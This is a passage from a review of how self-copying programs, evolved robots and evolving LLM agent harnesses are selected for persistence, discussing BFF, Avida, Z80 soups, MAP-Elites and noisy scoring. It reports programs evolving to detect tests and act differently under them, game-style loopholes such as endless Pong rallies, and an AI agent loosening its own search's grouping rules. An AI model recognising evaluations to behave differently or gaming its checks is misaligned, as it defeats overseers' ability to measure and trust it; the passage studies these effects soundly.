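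The same thing happened in other languages, but at very different speeds. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, nearly all runs changed within 1,000 epochs. The team also simulated the Z80, a real microprocessor, with 16-byte programs on a grid. Replicators that copied themselves through the processor's stack (a temporary store) usually spread first. Replicators that used its instructions for copying blocks of memory later displaced them.

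In a different Forth experiment, all the code sat on one long tape and execution could begin anywhere. The replicators that evolved there usually had a fairly long stretch of useless code before a short working part. The researchers think this is probably because a replicator fails if execution starts in the middle of its working part, and padding makes that less likely. Padding also takes up room, which reduces the number of copies, so selection apparently favored a compromise between the number of copies and how reliably they work.

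### Appearing and taking over

Two years later, members of the same team revised part of this explanation in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They used a test that can recognise a single replicator before it spreads. The test runs a program next to random bytes, then runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and continues for five generations in several separate lines. A program passes if enough bytes, normally 48 out of 64, survive in the same positions.

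The researchers tested whether interaction between programs is an especially good way to find replicators by comparing the soup with two simpler procedures in which programs never interacted. One generated new random programs, and the other repeatedly mutated existing ones. The researchers also varied the proportion of random bytes that were instructions.

| Source of new programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
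|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| Mutation of 1 byte in 100, all values equally likely | 440 million |
| Mutation of 1 byte in 100, half of the new bytes instructions | 4.1 million |

Plain mutation did slightly better than interaction with a suitable mix of bytes and a rate of change similar to the soup's. It did better still, at about 990,000 programs, when the mix also favoured the value 64, which makes it easier for a program to start writing exactly one program-length from where it reads. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search.

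However, mutation that used no knowledge of the language was nearly 90 times slower than the soup. The better byte mixes were chosen by people who knew which bytes were instructions, help the soup did not have. The soup's interactions do shift its mix of bytes in a useful direction, and new random programs drawn from that mix needed only 1.7 million attempts to produce a replicator. The 2024 finding that replicators arise without outside mutation therefore still stands, but there is less reason to think that programs modifying one another is a special route to self-replication.

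Replicators must interact with other programs to take over, however, because otherwise they have nothing to copy themselves onto. Knierim and colleagues also ran soups that blocked programs from building long or complicated sequences by combining pieces they had copied earlier. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over. Even when programs could not copy at all and could only add one to a byte or subtract one from it, code capable of self-replication appeared in 40% of runs after 50 million epochs.

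This distinction affects how to interpret the earlier percentages, because a soup that never changes may have contained several replicators that a neighbour overwrote before they could multiply. In the seeded runs of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, even a working replicator usually failed to take over within 128 epochs. One reason is that half of the time it lands on the right-hand side of its first pair, where the other program runs first and may destroy it.

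### Conditions for self-copying

Tierra and the BFF soup differ a good deal, but share four features that let self-copying programs spread and evolve. The ten-program sorting run described at the start has three of them.

| Condition | Tierra | BFF soup | Sorting run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates are code that the system executes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Their code can write where another candidate's code will be | In a new block for a child | Anywhere in a partner's 64 bytes | No, the run makes the copies |
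| Space is limited | The reaper starts at 80% full | Every copy overwrites something | Ten places |
| Copies can differ from the original | Flipped bits and faulty instructions | Mutation and partial overwriting | Random changes made by the run |

Programs can displace living competitors without being able to overwrite them. Tierra's programs can't overwrite one another, but the reaper clears space for their children, so successful copiers still displace the rest. Copiers compete because space is limited. If memory were unlimited, fast copiers would become a growing share of the population without pushing anything out.

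Copying errors differ from the other three conditions because a perfect replicator could fill a soup without them. Even the first replicator can arise without outside noise, as the BFF runs with no mutation show. But without copying errors, replicators could never give rise to parasites, resistance or shorter programs. Too many errors can kill a population. Two of Ray's populations died after their programs had grown about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same, probably because hardly any program could still produce a working copy.

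Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee that a replicator will appear. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in a soup of the same design. The shortest replicator they could write for it was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Starting from random bytes, neither version produced a replicator in billions of executions. The replicators that first arose in the other languages were all much shorter, which suggests that the length of the simplest replicator strongly affects how long one takes to appear. When they put one of their hand-written replicators into a SUBLEQ soup, its copies often took over quickly.

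## Adding a designer's task to a population that reproduces by itself

In 1992 Chris Adami tried to get Tierra's programs to do arithmetic. The programs reproduced by copying themselves, so Adami could not simply pick the ones that did arithmetic well as parents. Instead, he gave a program extra processor time if, for example, it output the sum of two of its inputs. Ofria and Wilke explain in *Avida* that this works only if the bonus exceeds the time the calculation takes, because only the surplus can go into copying.

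Any task added to a self-reproducing population must meet a version of this condition. The designer can make solving the task lead to more copies or a longer life, but candidates may have easier ways to get both.

### Paying for answers with processor time

Adami got some simple tasks to evolve in Tierra, and in 1993 began building a new system, Avida, with Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown. Each Avida program occupies one cell in a world with a fixed number of cells and copies itself one instruction at a time. A number called merit sets how fast each program runs, so a program with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same time.

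The default environment rewards nine logic operations, such as AND and OR, which a program can perform on numbers it reads in. According to *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, performing one of these operations changes the merit of the program's offspring by a factor set by the experimenter. A program can earn each reward only once per generation, so it gains nothing by repeating the easiest operation.

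Suppose a program needs 400 instructions to copy itself, and a logic operation adds 40. The copying rate is the running speed divided by the number of instructions per copy, so adding the operation speeds up copying only if the reward raises the running speed by more than 10%. A reward that doubles the running speed makes the program copy about 1.8 times as fast. But a program that skips the operation and copies itself in 220 instructions is just as fast, and one that needs only 200 is faster. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* explicitly distinguishes the rewards, which the experimenter sets, from the replication rates, which the experimenter does not set.

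Solving a task does not protect a program from deletion. Each new copy goes into a nearby cell and replaces any program already there, even one that has not reproduced. The experimenter usually sets the system to replace either a random neighbour or the oldest one. With random replacement, about half of all programs die before they leave any offspring. Replacing the oldest gives programs a more equal chance of reproducing, and evolution goes faster. In the notation used earlier, the task reward affects b, the number of offspring, while the replacement rule determines s, the chance of being kept.

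Avida can also preserve programs that do nothing useful, because by default a program dies only when another program's copy takes its cell. A population that loses the ability to copy can therefore stay in place indefinitely. Ofria and Wilke warn that this can confuse an experimenter who does not notice it. The experiments on genetic robustness avoided the problem by removing any program that executed 2,000 instructions without completing a copy.

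### Solving polynomials in a digital soup

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) set a task for programs that, unlike Avida's, also had to evolve the ability to copy themselves. They built on the Z80 version of the soup that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had studied. The population started as 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each, divided into 32 niches. Each niche was a grid of 128 by 128 programs with its own polynomial to calculate, such as 2n or n³ + n² + n. The Z80 has no multiply instruction, so the harder polynomials require loops of repeated addition.

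The soup ran for a million epochs. In each one, the system did the following:

1. It gave every program a one in 64 chance of a random change to one byte.
2. It paired programs, usually with a neighbour but 5% of the time with a program from anywhere in the population.
3. It tested the first program in each pair, alone, on three inputs between 0 and 15.
4. It let the pair interact with a probability of 0.3 if the program failed the test. If the program passed, the probability was 1, minus a charge for running time.
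5. In an interaction, it joined, ran and split the two programs as in the earlier soup, with a limit of 512 instructions.

A program that passed the test got up to 3.3 times as many chances to run and overwrite its partner, but a partner that ran first could still overwrite it. As in Avida, the reward affected births but did not protect programs from deletion. The extra chances also did not help a program that had no copying code.

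The first replicators to spread consisted of a long chain of paired "load" and "push" instructions, and each pair wrote two bytes into the partner's half of the memory. A full copy required all 32 bytes, which left no room for arithmetic. These replicators had only the baseline chance of interacting, but they could use their interactions to copy themselves. As they spread, they displaced programs that could solve a task, and the number of solved tasks fell.

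The number of solved tasks recovered when a more compact replicator took over. It used LDIR, a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. A working version needs only four bytes, which leaves 28 for other purposes. These programs could both reproduce and calculate, and task-solving grew only after they appeared.

The reward sped up this change but was not the only cause. When Cicala and colleagues removed the test, LDIR replicators still took over, only more slowly. Every program in those runs interacted with a probability of 1, so a shortage of interactions cannot explain the slower takeover. LDIR replicators also tolerate mutation much better, since a change to any of the 28 spare bytes leaves the copying intact. The team mutated and recopied each type one, four or eight times, and LDIR programs remained able to copy themselves most often in all three tests. This is the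 same kind of persistence pressure that favoured the change-tolerant sorting programs. Here it helped the designer, because the replicator that best tolerated mutation also left the most bytes free for the task. If that replicator had needed all 32 bytes, the reward would have had to overcome its advantage.

The team then disabled LDIR and its close relatives, except for LDD, an instruction that copies one byte at a time. The population evolved replicators that put LDD inside a loop, and one 11-byte example was again shorter and sturdier than the load–push chain. These replicators consistently took over when the task was in place, though much more slowly than LDIR replicators had, while without the task the takeover was still incomplete after ten million epochs. The task therefore affected copying most clearly when the better method was harder to evolve.

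### Programs that halted during the test

A program that passes after an average of k steps has a 1 − C × k/512 chance of interacting, where C is the strength of the penalty for running time. The standard setting was 0.3, and the team also tried values from 0 to 0.7, with 100 runs for each of eight settings. At 0.7, a correct program that uses all 512 steps has a 0.3 chance of interacting, the same as one that fails.

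Programs evolved to stop as soon as they had an answer, and the average running time fell as the penalty for running time rose. But stopping early can interfere with reproduction, because the same code runs in the test and in the interaction. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that halted in the test but kept going in the interaction. These programs halted only if a part of the processor called register D was not zero. D differs between the two as a side effect of the set-up. The test puts its input in D, so D is non-zero for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, while an interaction always starts with D at zero. Such programs became more common as the penalty rose, although the correlation was weak (0.21 over 800 runs).

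Some programs used the same cue to skip copying during the test, when copying is wasted because the system discards the partner's half of the memory afterwards. In one program that calculates n², the two bytes of the LDIR instruction are read as part of an address during most tests, so no copying happens. When D is zero, the program jumps back to a slightly different starting point, and the same two bytes run as LDIR. Skipping the copy saves 32 to 46 steps. At the standard charge, saving 46 steps raises the chance of interacting by only 2.7 percentage points, but selection was able to build on an advantage of about that size.

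These programs still gave correct answers, so the designer lost nothing. In a well-known Avida incident, by contrast, programs evolved to recognise a test and stop copying while it lasted, which defeated the test's purpose. The polynomial solvers show that candidates can evolve to behave differently under test even when they are only 32 bytes long and nobody has planted a cue.

### What self-copying cost the task

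Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the system did the copying. An interaction replaced the second program with an exact copy of the first. Both versions had 2,000 runs.

| Type of polynomial | Runs that solved each task when programs copied themselves | Runs that solved each task when the system copied them |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (18 tasks) | Large majority | Large majority |
| Quadratic (10 tasks) | About 50–60% | Over 96% on average |
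| Cubic (4 tasks) | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

A niche counted as solved if at least 10% of its programs gave the right answer for all 16 inputs, so most programs in a solved niche could still fail. The team attributes the gap to the free space and perfect copying in the second version. One program that evolved in the second version computes n + 1 by loading the input, adding one and halting, which takes three bytes and three steps. Its self-copying counterpart uses nine bytes and 15 steps.

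With self-copying, the ancestors of the solution to a given polynomial came from a wider range of other niches than in the hard-wired version, even when the team raised that version's mutation rate to compensate. This variety is interesting for the study of evolution, but it did not lead to more solutions.

A strong reward was not enough by itself in either case. When the whole population worked on one polynomial, it could solve at most the 15 easiest of the 32, even though that gave the task 32 times as many programs as a single niche had. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. When the niches were completely isolated from each other, programs solved nothing beyond linear polynomials. Drawing 5% of partners from other niches let solutions to easy polynomials spread and become starting points for harder ones. If no program within reach can solve the task,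 all programs interact at the baseline rate, and selection can act only on differences in copying.

### Robots that have to spread and collect

A designer can also reward the task when a robot's next program is chosen, while the environment determines which programs are available to choose from. This approach grew out of mEDEA, an algorithm for groups of robots that Nicolas Bredeche and colleagues published in 2012. Each robot has a genome, usually the settings of a small neural network that steers it, and broadcasts copies to nearby robots. When its fixed lifetime ends, it randomly picks one of the genomes it has received and starts again with a mutated copy. mEDEA doesn't score the genomes, so the ones that spread are those that make robots move around and meet others.

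Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, added a task and called the result MONEE. They simulated 100 robots in an arena with 150 green and 150 red pucks, which the robots collected by driving over them. After about 2,000 time steps, a robot stops for 200 steps and becomes an "egg" that receives genomes from passing robots. Each genome arrives with a count of the pucks its robot has collected, and the egg favours genomes with high counts. A genome's spread therefore depends on both reaching eggs and having a higher puck count than the other genomes there.

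Over 64 runs of a million steps, the robots learned to collect far more pucks than robots whose eggs selected genomes at random. Genomes reached eggs at about the same rate in both cases, roughly 40 per 1,000 steps. The task did not hinder the spread of genomes, but this was an easy test because a robot that drives around a lot will both meet eggs and find pucks.

The balance between the two kinds of selection changed during the runs. At first, a robot's number of offspring depended slightly on the distance it travelled and hardly at all on pucks. Once nearly all the robots travelled far, pucks predicted offspring better than distance did. Haasdijk and colleagues found that halving the lifetime increased the selection for pucks by orders of magnitude. They measured selection by the p-value of a statistical test on the robots that finished their lives in each 5,000-step interval. Shorter lives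 put more robots in each interval, which lowers p-values even if selection is no stronger, so the real increase may have been smaller.

In a further experiment, the designers wanted the group to collect both colours, but they set spreading against this goal by slowing down any robot that did not specialise in one. A robot with equal numbers of each moved at half speed and so reached fewer eggs. In most runs, the group then collected almost only one colour. MONEE can counter this with an exchange rate that makes the scarcer colour worth more inside each egg. With the exchange rate, the robots collected roughly equal amounts of both colours unless the speed penalty was too severe.

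Haasdijk (2015), in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, tested a more direct conflict by making the pucks poisonous. Each puck cut the collecting robot's remaining lifetime by a fixed percentage, set between 0 and 50%. At 10%, a robot with 1,000 steps left would have 900 after one puck and 810 after two. When eggs chose at random, the robots evolved to avoid the poison. When eggs favoured high puck counts, the robots collected pucks at nearly the same rate per active step at poison levels up to 20%. The rate fell noticeably at 50% but was still far above that of robots with no task.

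This surprised Haasdijk, since a robot that dies young spreads its genome less. A simplified case suggests how it can happen. Suppose every egg receives two genomes and selects the one whose robot collected more pucks. While collectors are rare, a collector's genome nearly always competes with the genome of a robot that avoids pucks, and is selected. An avoider's genome usually competes with another avoider's, and is selected half the time. A collector that reaches six eggs then leaves six offspring, while an avoider that reaches ten leaves five. Collecting spreads as long as it reduces the number of eggs a robot reaches by less than half. The advantage disappears in eggs that receive only one genome, which fits the earlier finding that selection for pucks was weak when robots could transmit only over very short distances.

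Haasdijk explained the result by the relative strength of the two pressures. In the runs without a task, the correlation between distance travelled and offspring was about 0.1. The correlation between pucks and offspring was higher, though only slightly at the 50% poison level. This comparison is rough because the correlations come from different runs and concern different behaviour. The poison experiment is stronger evidence because it shows directly how much lifetime the robots lost by doing the task.

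### Making the task a condition of survival

Another option is to give no task reward and have the environment kill candidates that do not do the task. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, tried this with small neural networks in video games and simulated robots. The networks occupied a row of cells, and at every time step each had some chance that the system would put a mutated copy of it in a neighbouring cell, if that cell was empty. Networks that lived longer therefore left more copies. Because the system made the copies, the networks did not copy themselves in the sense used here, despite the paper's title.

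This worked well when the task was to stay alive. In one test, a network had to balance a pole on a moving cart and died if the pole fell. The first 200 networks survived for about 100 time steps on average. Soon after the 300th network, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants filled the row.

In the Atari games, selection favored survival even when it conflicted with the game's usual goal. A network playing Pong died when it conceded a point and got nothing for scoring one. The population found a position where the paddle could stay still while the opponent returned the ball to the same place forever. In Space Invaders, shooting the last alien ends the game, so the networks destroyed all the others and then dodged its fire. One version of Boxing killed a network as soon as its opponent was ahead on points. Early on, networks that beat the opponent quickly lived longer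 and spread. They later lost out to networks that scored only when necessary, because reaching 100 points ended the fight before the two-minute clock ran out.

Schmidgall and Hays got closer to the usual goals by adding a store of energy that ran down over time. A network could refill it only by making progress at the task. In Pong, that meant scoring points at regular intervals, and the networks found a paddle position that scored the maximum without conceding any. In BattleZone, a tank game, networks without the energy rule avoided the enemy and drove aimlessly. With the rule, the evolved network destroyed a median of 102 vehicles per game.

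The rule still left room for unintended methods. A robot arm that had to touch a series of targets evolved to spin rapidly through every possible target position. When movement used energy, the arm went back to slow, precise reaching. An energy requirement also sets only a minimum. Once a simulated running robot could move well enough to avoid starving, the networks stopped dying. No more cells became free, so selection for speed ended. The robot's running was still competitive with standard training. Schmidgall and Hays report the first solution they obtained for each environment, which guards against cherry-picking but does not show how often each kind of solution would appear.

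Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, found a similar pattern with a simulated single-celled organism. Each controller had a limited lifetime that ran down 20 times more slowly near food. When a controller expired, a mutated copy of a surviving one replaced it. A crude guidance signal already pushed the body towards the food. Selection settled on a constant backward push that happened to hold the body just inside the feeding area, instead of the steering with local sensors that it was supposed to produce. A hand-built controller that used the sensors stayed near the food for longer, so selection had not found the best available way to persist. When Shkolnikov made the guidance signal out of date, the push stopped working and controllers that used the sensors evolved. Time near food rose from 3% to between 68% and 86%.

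### The coupling each design needs

These systems reward the task at different points in a candidate's life, so different conditions have to hold for task-solving to spread.

| Design | What solving the task brings | Condition for the task to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Avida | Faster running | Speed rises by a larger factor than the number of instructions per copy |
| Z80 soup | More chances to overwrite a partner | Copying code and task code fit in the same program |
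| MONEE | A better chance of being chosen inside an egg | The gain inside eggs outweighs any loss in the number of eggs reached |
| Energy rule | A longer life | There is no easier way to stay alive |

If candidates earn extra copies by doing the task, the designer has to set the size of the reward, and should compare it with what a candidate could gain by neglecting the task and copying faster. If candidates must do the task to survive, the size of the reward matters less and loopholes matter more. One easy way to stay alive is enough to make the task irrelevant, as the endless rally in Pong showed.

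A longer life also has to lead to more copies, and it doesn't always. In *Increasing Reward in Biased Natural Selection Decreases Task Performance*, a 2016 talk, Haasdijk described robots that earned extra lifetime for each puck they collected, while their eggs selected genomes at random. The robots learned to collect pucks, but they collected fewer with each increase in the reward tested. Part of the reason was that longer lives left fewer opportunities to spread a genome, presumably because a robot becomes an egg only at the end of its life.

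## Archive rules that decide which candidates are kept

When the run makes every copy, selection for persistence can only come from the run's own rules. The rule for keeping candidates matters a lot, because each extra step a candidate stays in the archive gives it another chance to become a parent.

Most runs use one of five retention rules or a mixture of them.

| Rule | How long a candidate stays | Weak candidates that can stay |
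|---|---|---|
| Keep the best | While its score is among the highest | Those with one lucky score |
| Replace within a cell | Until a better scorer of the same type arrives | Those of a type that few others reach |
| Keep what is novel | Permanently, if it was unusual on arrival | Anything odd |
| Keep everything | Permanently | All of them, and the oldest get the most chances to reproduce |
| Remove the oldest | For a fixed time | Any, but only briefly |

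An advantage creates persistence pressure if it goes to candidates with a particular feature that their children can inherit, even when those candidates' true average scores are the same as everyone else's. An advantage that falls on candidates at random only adds noise.

### Lucky scores

Suppose 80 agents all have a true success rate of 0.5, and a run tests each one on 60 tasks. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.25/60), or about 0.065, and the best of the 80 scores will average nearly 0.66, or just over 39 tasks. If the run keeps the top agent and never re-tests it, a new agent has to beat that score to replace it. An agent of the same ability has about a 1 in 150 chance of solving more than 39 tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 0.6 has only an 18% chance, so the run would usually reject a real improvement.

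Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of this effect. In its simplest form, the best candidate's score exceeds its true value by an average of

(1 − h) × σ × κ

σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. κ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of K scores exceeds the average, which is about 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.43 for 80. In the example, h is zero and σ is 0.065, so the excess is 0.065 × 2.43, or about 0.16. If the agents' true success rates varied as much as the noise did, h would be 0.5 and σ about 0.091, and the top score would be about 0.11 too high.

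Hu and Tang tested loops in which small language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better than the current version. When a loop reused the same 16 test items, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on 600 separate items. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They found the same problem in GEPA, a method that evolves a pool of prompts. With 16 items, GEPA's measured gain on a question-sorting task was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2.

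A lucky score may also keep a run stuck on one candidate, because each challenger has to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang's results are consistent with this, but they could not show that it made the final candidates worse. Drawing new test items every generation did not help in the one setting where they tried it, and stricter acceptance rules did not improve whole runs. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 items that the loop never used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, though a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

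When a run uses very few tests, its selection barely separates good changes from bad ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives Self-Evolution*, tracked particular pieces of agents' prompts and code while GEPA rewrote them. When GEPA compared each child with its parent on only three games, the accepted rewrites had lost a tracked piece 29 times, close to the 30.2 expected if acceptance were unrelated to the loss. With ten games per decision, losses among accepted rewrites fell to about a seventh of the expected number, mostly because rewrites that deleted a piece also tended to break the file.

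None of these results shows persistence pressure. Children don't inherit a lucky score, so if a child of the 0.66 agent is no better than its parent, it will average 0.5 on its own test. The agent's other features spread with it, but in a second run a different agent would get the lucky score.

That changes if luck consistently affects some agents' scores more than others'. Suppose 40 of the 80 agents are erratic, with the same average score of 0.5 but twice the standard deviation, perhaps because their successes come in clumps. The highest score among the steady agents would average about 0.64, and the highest among the erratic ones about 0.78, so an erratic agent would nearly always rank first. If children inherit the erratic behaviour, a rule that keeps the agent with the best score and never re-tests it will select for that behaviour.

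### One place for each type

MAP-Elites is the best-known algorithm that keeps candidates for being different as well as good. It sorts them into a grid of cells according to what they do. For a walking robot, the grid might record how much the robot uses each leg. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, describe the loop:

1. The run picks parents from the archive, with an equal chance for each.
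2. It alters copies of them and tests the results.
3. It puts each child in the cell that matches its behaviour if the cell is empty or the child scores higher than the occupant.

A candidate with a score of 0.2 in a cell that nothing else reaches therefore has as many children per step as one with a score of 0.9, and may stay for the whole run. Designers want this because a poor candidate can lead to a good one. It still counts as persistence pressure, since two candidates with equal scores can have very different lifetimes depending on how many rivals land in their cells. However, a lineage cannot multiply inside one cell, because a child that lands in its parent's cell has to replace the parent to be kept.

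A lineage can spread by occupying several cells, and erratic behaviour makes that easier. In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*, Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020) evolved controllers for simulated drone swarms. They calculated each controller's score directly from its settings, so the score did not vary between simulations. A controller's cell in the archive did vary, because it depended on how well the swarm explored an area, maintained a radio network and located a transmitter in a given simulation. An archive built with one simulation per controller held 2,937 controllers. When the team re-tested each of them 100 times, only 700 remained in the archive, probably because many of the others moved into cells that were already occupied.

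Controllers at the edge of the grid were often there because of an unusual result. Engebraaten and colleagues therefore suggested that MAP-Elites may favour erratic controllers, which occasionally land in a cell that is hard to reach. The scores were exact, so lucky scores cannot explain this effect. This effect is the clearest example of persistence pressure among these studies, but the team inferred it from the controllers' final places in the grid and did not measure how long erratic ones lasted.

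Flageat and Cully measured how repeatable controllers were on two simulated walking robots. Standard MAP-Elites kept significantly less repeatable controllers than methods that re-tested the whole archive every generation. Their explanation is that erratic controllers fill several cells and so survive better. Noise also affected the scores in these tests, so lucky scores may account for part of the difference.

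When Flageat and Cully re-tested both archives, MAP-Elites did worse on one of the two robots than a version that filled the archive with randomly generated controllers. Evolution produces many similar controllers, and each one is another chance at a lucky result.

Re-testing can correct this, but the details matter. Flageat and Cully compared several remedies on four simulated robots:

- **Testing each newcomer a fixed number of times before admitting it.** This did surprisingly badly, probably because it shut out early controllers that were still unreliable but could have led to better ones.
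- **Re-testing the whole archive every generation and averaging the results.** Lucky candidates soon lose their places. But a newcomer with one good test can displace an occupant with many, so another version also tests newcomers about as often as the typical occupant. Both versions clearly outperformed the other methods on the hardest robot.
- **Keeping several candidates in each cell and letting any newcomer replace any of them.** This method comes from *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) and needs no re-testing. A type of controller lasts in a cell only if its descendants keep landing there. It did best on the other three robots.

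Even with perfect measurements, a designer may have to choose between a high score and a repeatable one. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) gives the example of a controller that makes a robot walk very fast but also fall more often.

If an archive's cells are too narrow, one lineage can fill many of them with candidates that differ only trivially. In *Organon* (2026), an AI agent could change the rules of the search it was running. In one run, it grouped programs by running time and by hit rates on several datasets, and kept the best in each group. Near-duplicates still counted as different types, so the agent rounded the hit rates to two decimal places instead of three and widened the time bands from two seconds to five.

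### Archives that never remove anything

A novelty rule can ignore the score. *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (2023) added each pair of environment and agent it found to a list, unless the list already had a similar environment. The list was only a record. If a run drew its parents from such a list, the first candidate of each kind would stay permanently, even if the run later found a better one of the same kind.

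All candidates on the list would last equally long, so selection could act only on admission and on the choice of parents. A lineage would gain places by producing children unlike anything already there. In the sorting run described at the start, code that tolerated random changes had the advantage. Under a pure novelty rule, code that behaves very differently after each change could have the advantage instead. This would also be selection for persistence, but it would favor sensitivity to changes rather than tolerance of them.

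ShinkaEvolve, one of the systems that Li and colleagues tested, stores every program it evaluates, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive comes close to doing the same. If a run keeps everything, s is 1 for every candidate, and only the choice of parents can favor some candidates over others.

Even when parents are chosen at random, older candidates have more children on average because they have been in more draws. Suppose an archive grows by one candidate per step until it holds 1,000, and each step uses one randomly chosen parent. The tenth candidate to join will have about 4.7 children on average, and the 500th about 0.7. Children are always younger than their parents, so they cannot inherit this advantage. Age therefore doesn't steadily favour any trait, but it gives chance events in the first few steps a lasting influence on the archive.

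### Removing the oldest

A run can also give every candidate the same fixed lifetime. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used this rule to evolve designs for neural networks that classify images. The population held 100 trained models. At each step, the run drew 25 at random and altered a copy of the best one's design. It then trained the new model, added it to the population and removed the oldest. Every model therefore lasted about 100 steps, whatever its score.

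Training results are noisy, so some models score well by luck. The standard version of the algorithm removes the worst model in the sample, so a lucky model can stay for the whole run and have many children. Removing the oldest model instead gives every model a fixed lifetime. A design can then outlast its first model only by passing to descendants, and the algorithm trains and scores each of them again. Real and colleagues concluded that only designs that repeatedly train well can last.

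Removing the oldest candidate gave more accurate models in four of the five combinations of dataset and design options they tried. The exception had extremely short runs. They also tested their explanation on a toy problem where the only difficulty was noise. The score was the share of zeros in a string of bits, plus a small random error. The two rules did about equally well on short strings, and removing the oldest did better on long ones. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it for real networks, because faster turnover also keeps a population more varied.

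Luck can still affect the final result under this rule, because the algorithm returns the highest-scoring model from the entire run. To address this, Real and colleagues enlarged and retrained the best 20 models from each run.

A fixed lifetime removes differences in s but not in b. Many machines trained models at the same time in these runs, so a model that trained quickly could join the population and start reproducing sooner. Real and colleagues speculated that this was why the evolved models needed relatively little computing power, but they did not test the idea. If they were right, the runs had persistence pressure for speed, which was desirable in this case.

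Removing the oldest candidates may also strengthen selection for designs that still work when changed, because a design whose modified copies usually fail can no longer persist just by the original staying in the archive.

### Sixteen lineages of evolved agents

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) examined how these choices work out in current agents. Each run kept the language model, GPT-5.4, fixed and changed its harness (the scaffold around the model). The team combined four evolution methods with two harnesses and two sets of tasks, 97 in banking customer service and 89 in command-line computing, which gave 16 lineages.

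Three of the four methods admit every candidate that completes a valid evaluation, although one of them, GEPA, first requires a child to beat its parent on a small batch of tasks. The fourth, A-Evolve, admits a child only if it scores higher than its parent. The methods also choose parents differently. HyperAgents favours high scorers but reduces an agent's chances if it already has many children. This limits how much an agent can reproduce by staying in the archive, but its children start without that reduction.

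AHE always uses the newest eligible agent as the next parent, whatever its score. An agent only has to complete a valid evaluation to continue its lineage, and its score matters mainly in the final choice of champion. There is almost no selection for persistence or any other trait, because each agent has at most one successor and no rivals. AHE still raised the average success rate in all four settings, by 2.1 to 5.9 percentage points. The improvement presumably came mostly from the model that wrote the changes and from the final choice of champion.

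#### Tasks gained and lost

Wang and colleagues ran each starting agent and each champion eight times on every task. Eleven of the 16 champions had a higher average success rate than their starting agent. All 16 solved at least one task that their starting agent had failed all eight times, but each also failed every attempt at some tasks that its starting agent had solved at least once. One HyperAgents champion improved by 5.2 points on the banking tasks while gaining 13 tasks and losing ten.

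Chance alone would produce some of this turnover. If two identical agents each have a 10% success rate on a task, there is about a 25% probability that the first solves it at least once in eight attempts and the second never does. Ten such tasks would produce two or three losses on average, and as many gains, even if the agent hadn't changed. The study doesn't compare two sets of runs of the same starting agent, which would have measured this effect directly.

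Some changes were much too large for chance. On a database recovery task, one champion succeeded seven times out of eight, while the starting agent had always failed. Two identical agents would produce this result at most about once in 7,000 comparisons, whatever their shared success rate. The cause was also visible in the logs, because the starting agent lost the original log file while inspecting it and the champion made a copy first. Another champion fell from six successes to one on a graphics task after it started submitting a program that relied on a file missing from the test environment.

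These losses happen because selection is based on an average, so an agent that loses one ability can still be kept if it gains more elsewhere. They are evidence of noise and imprecise selection, and there is no sign that the lost abilities made agents harder to keep or copy.

#### Choosing the parent with the most potential

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the methods' parent-selection rules identify the parents most worth improving. For each pairing of harness and task set, they had each of the four champions produce three children by the same procedure. They defined the best parent as the one whose children improved on it most on average, and then applied three of the rules to the same four champions.

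| Tasks | First harness | Second harness | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 17.5% | 8.8% | 25% |
| Coding | 59.5% | 55.7% | 25% |

The table gives the average probability of choosing the best parent. The rules did worse than chance on banking tasks and much better on coding tasks, but each figure comes from a single group of four parents. A-Evolve always picks the top scorer, so each figure shifts by 33 points depending on whether the top scorer is the best parent.

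The parent with the highest test score was not the best parent in any of the four groups. This may be partly statistical. The study calculated improvement by subtracting the parent's own measured score, so a parent with a lucky score appeared to have less potential. The results suggest that a current score is an unreliable guide to future improvement. They are not evidence for or against persistence pressure, since the team didn't check whether the rules favoured some other feature among parents with equal scores.

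#### Replaying admission decisions

In another test, the team took four agents from each of the 16 lineages, including the starting agent and the champion, and replayed the decision about which to keep. They compared each method's original rule with a stricter one, which required a newcomer to beat the current agent's average and lose no more than a small amount on the tasks where it did worse. They identified the best agent through separate tests with eight runs per task.

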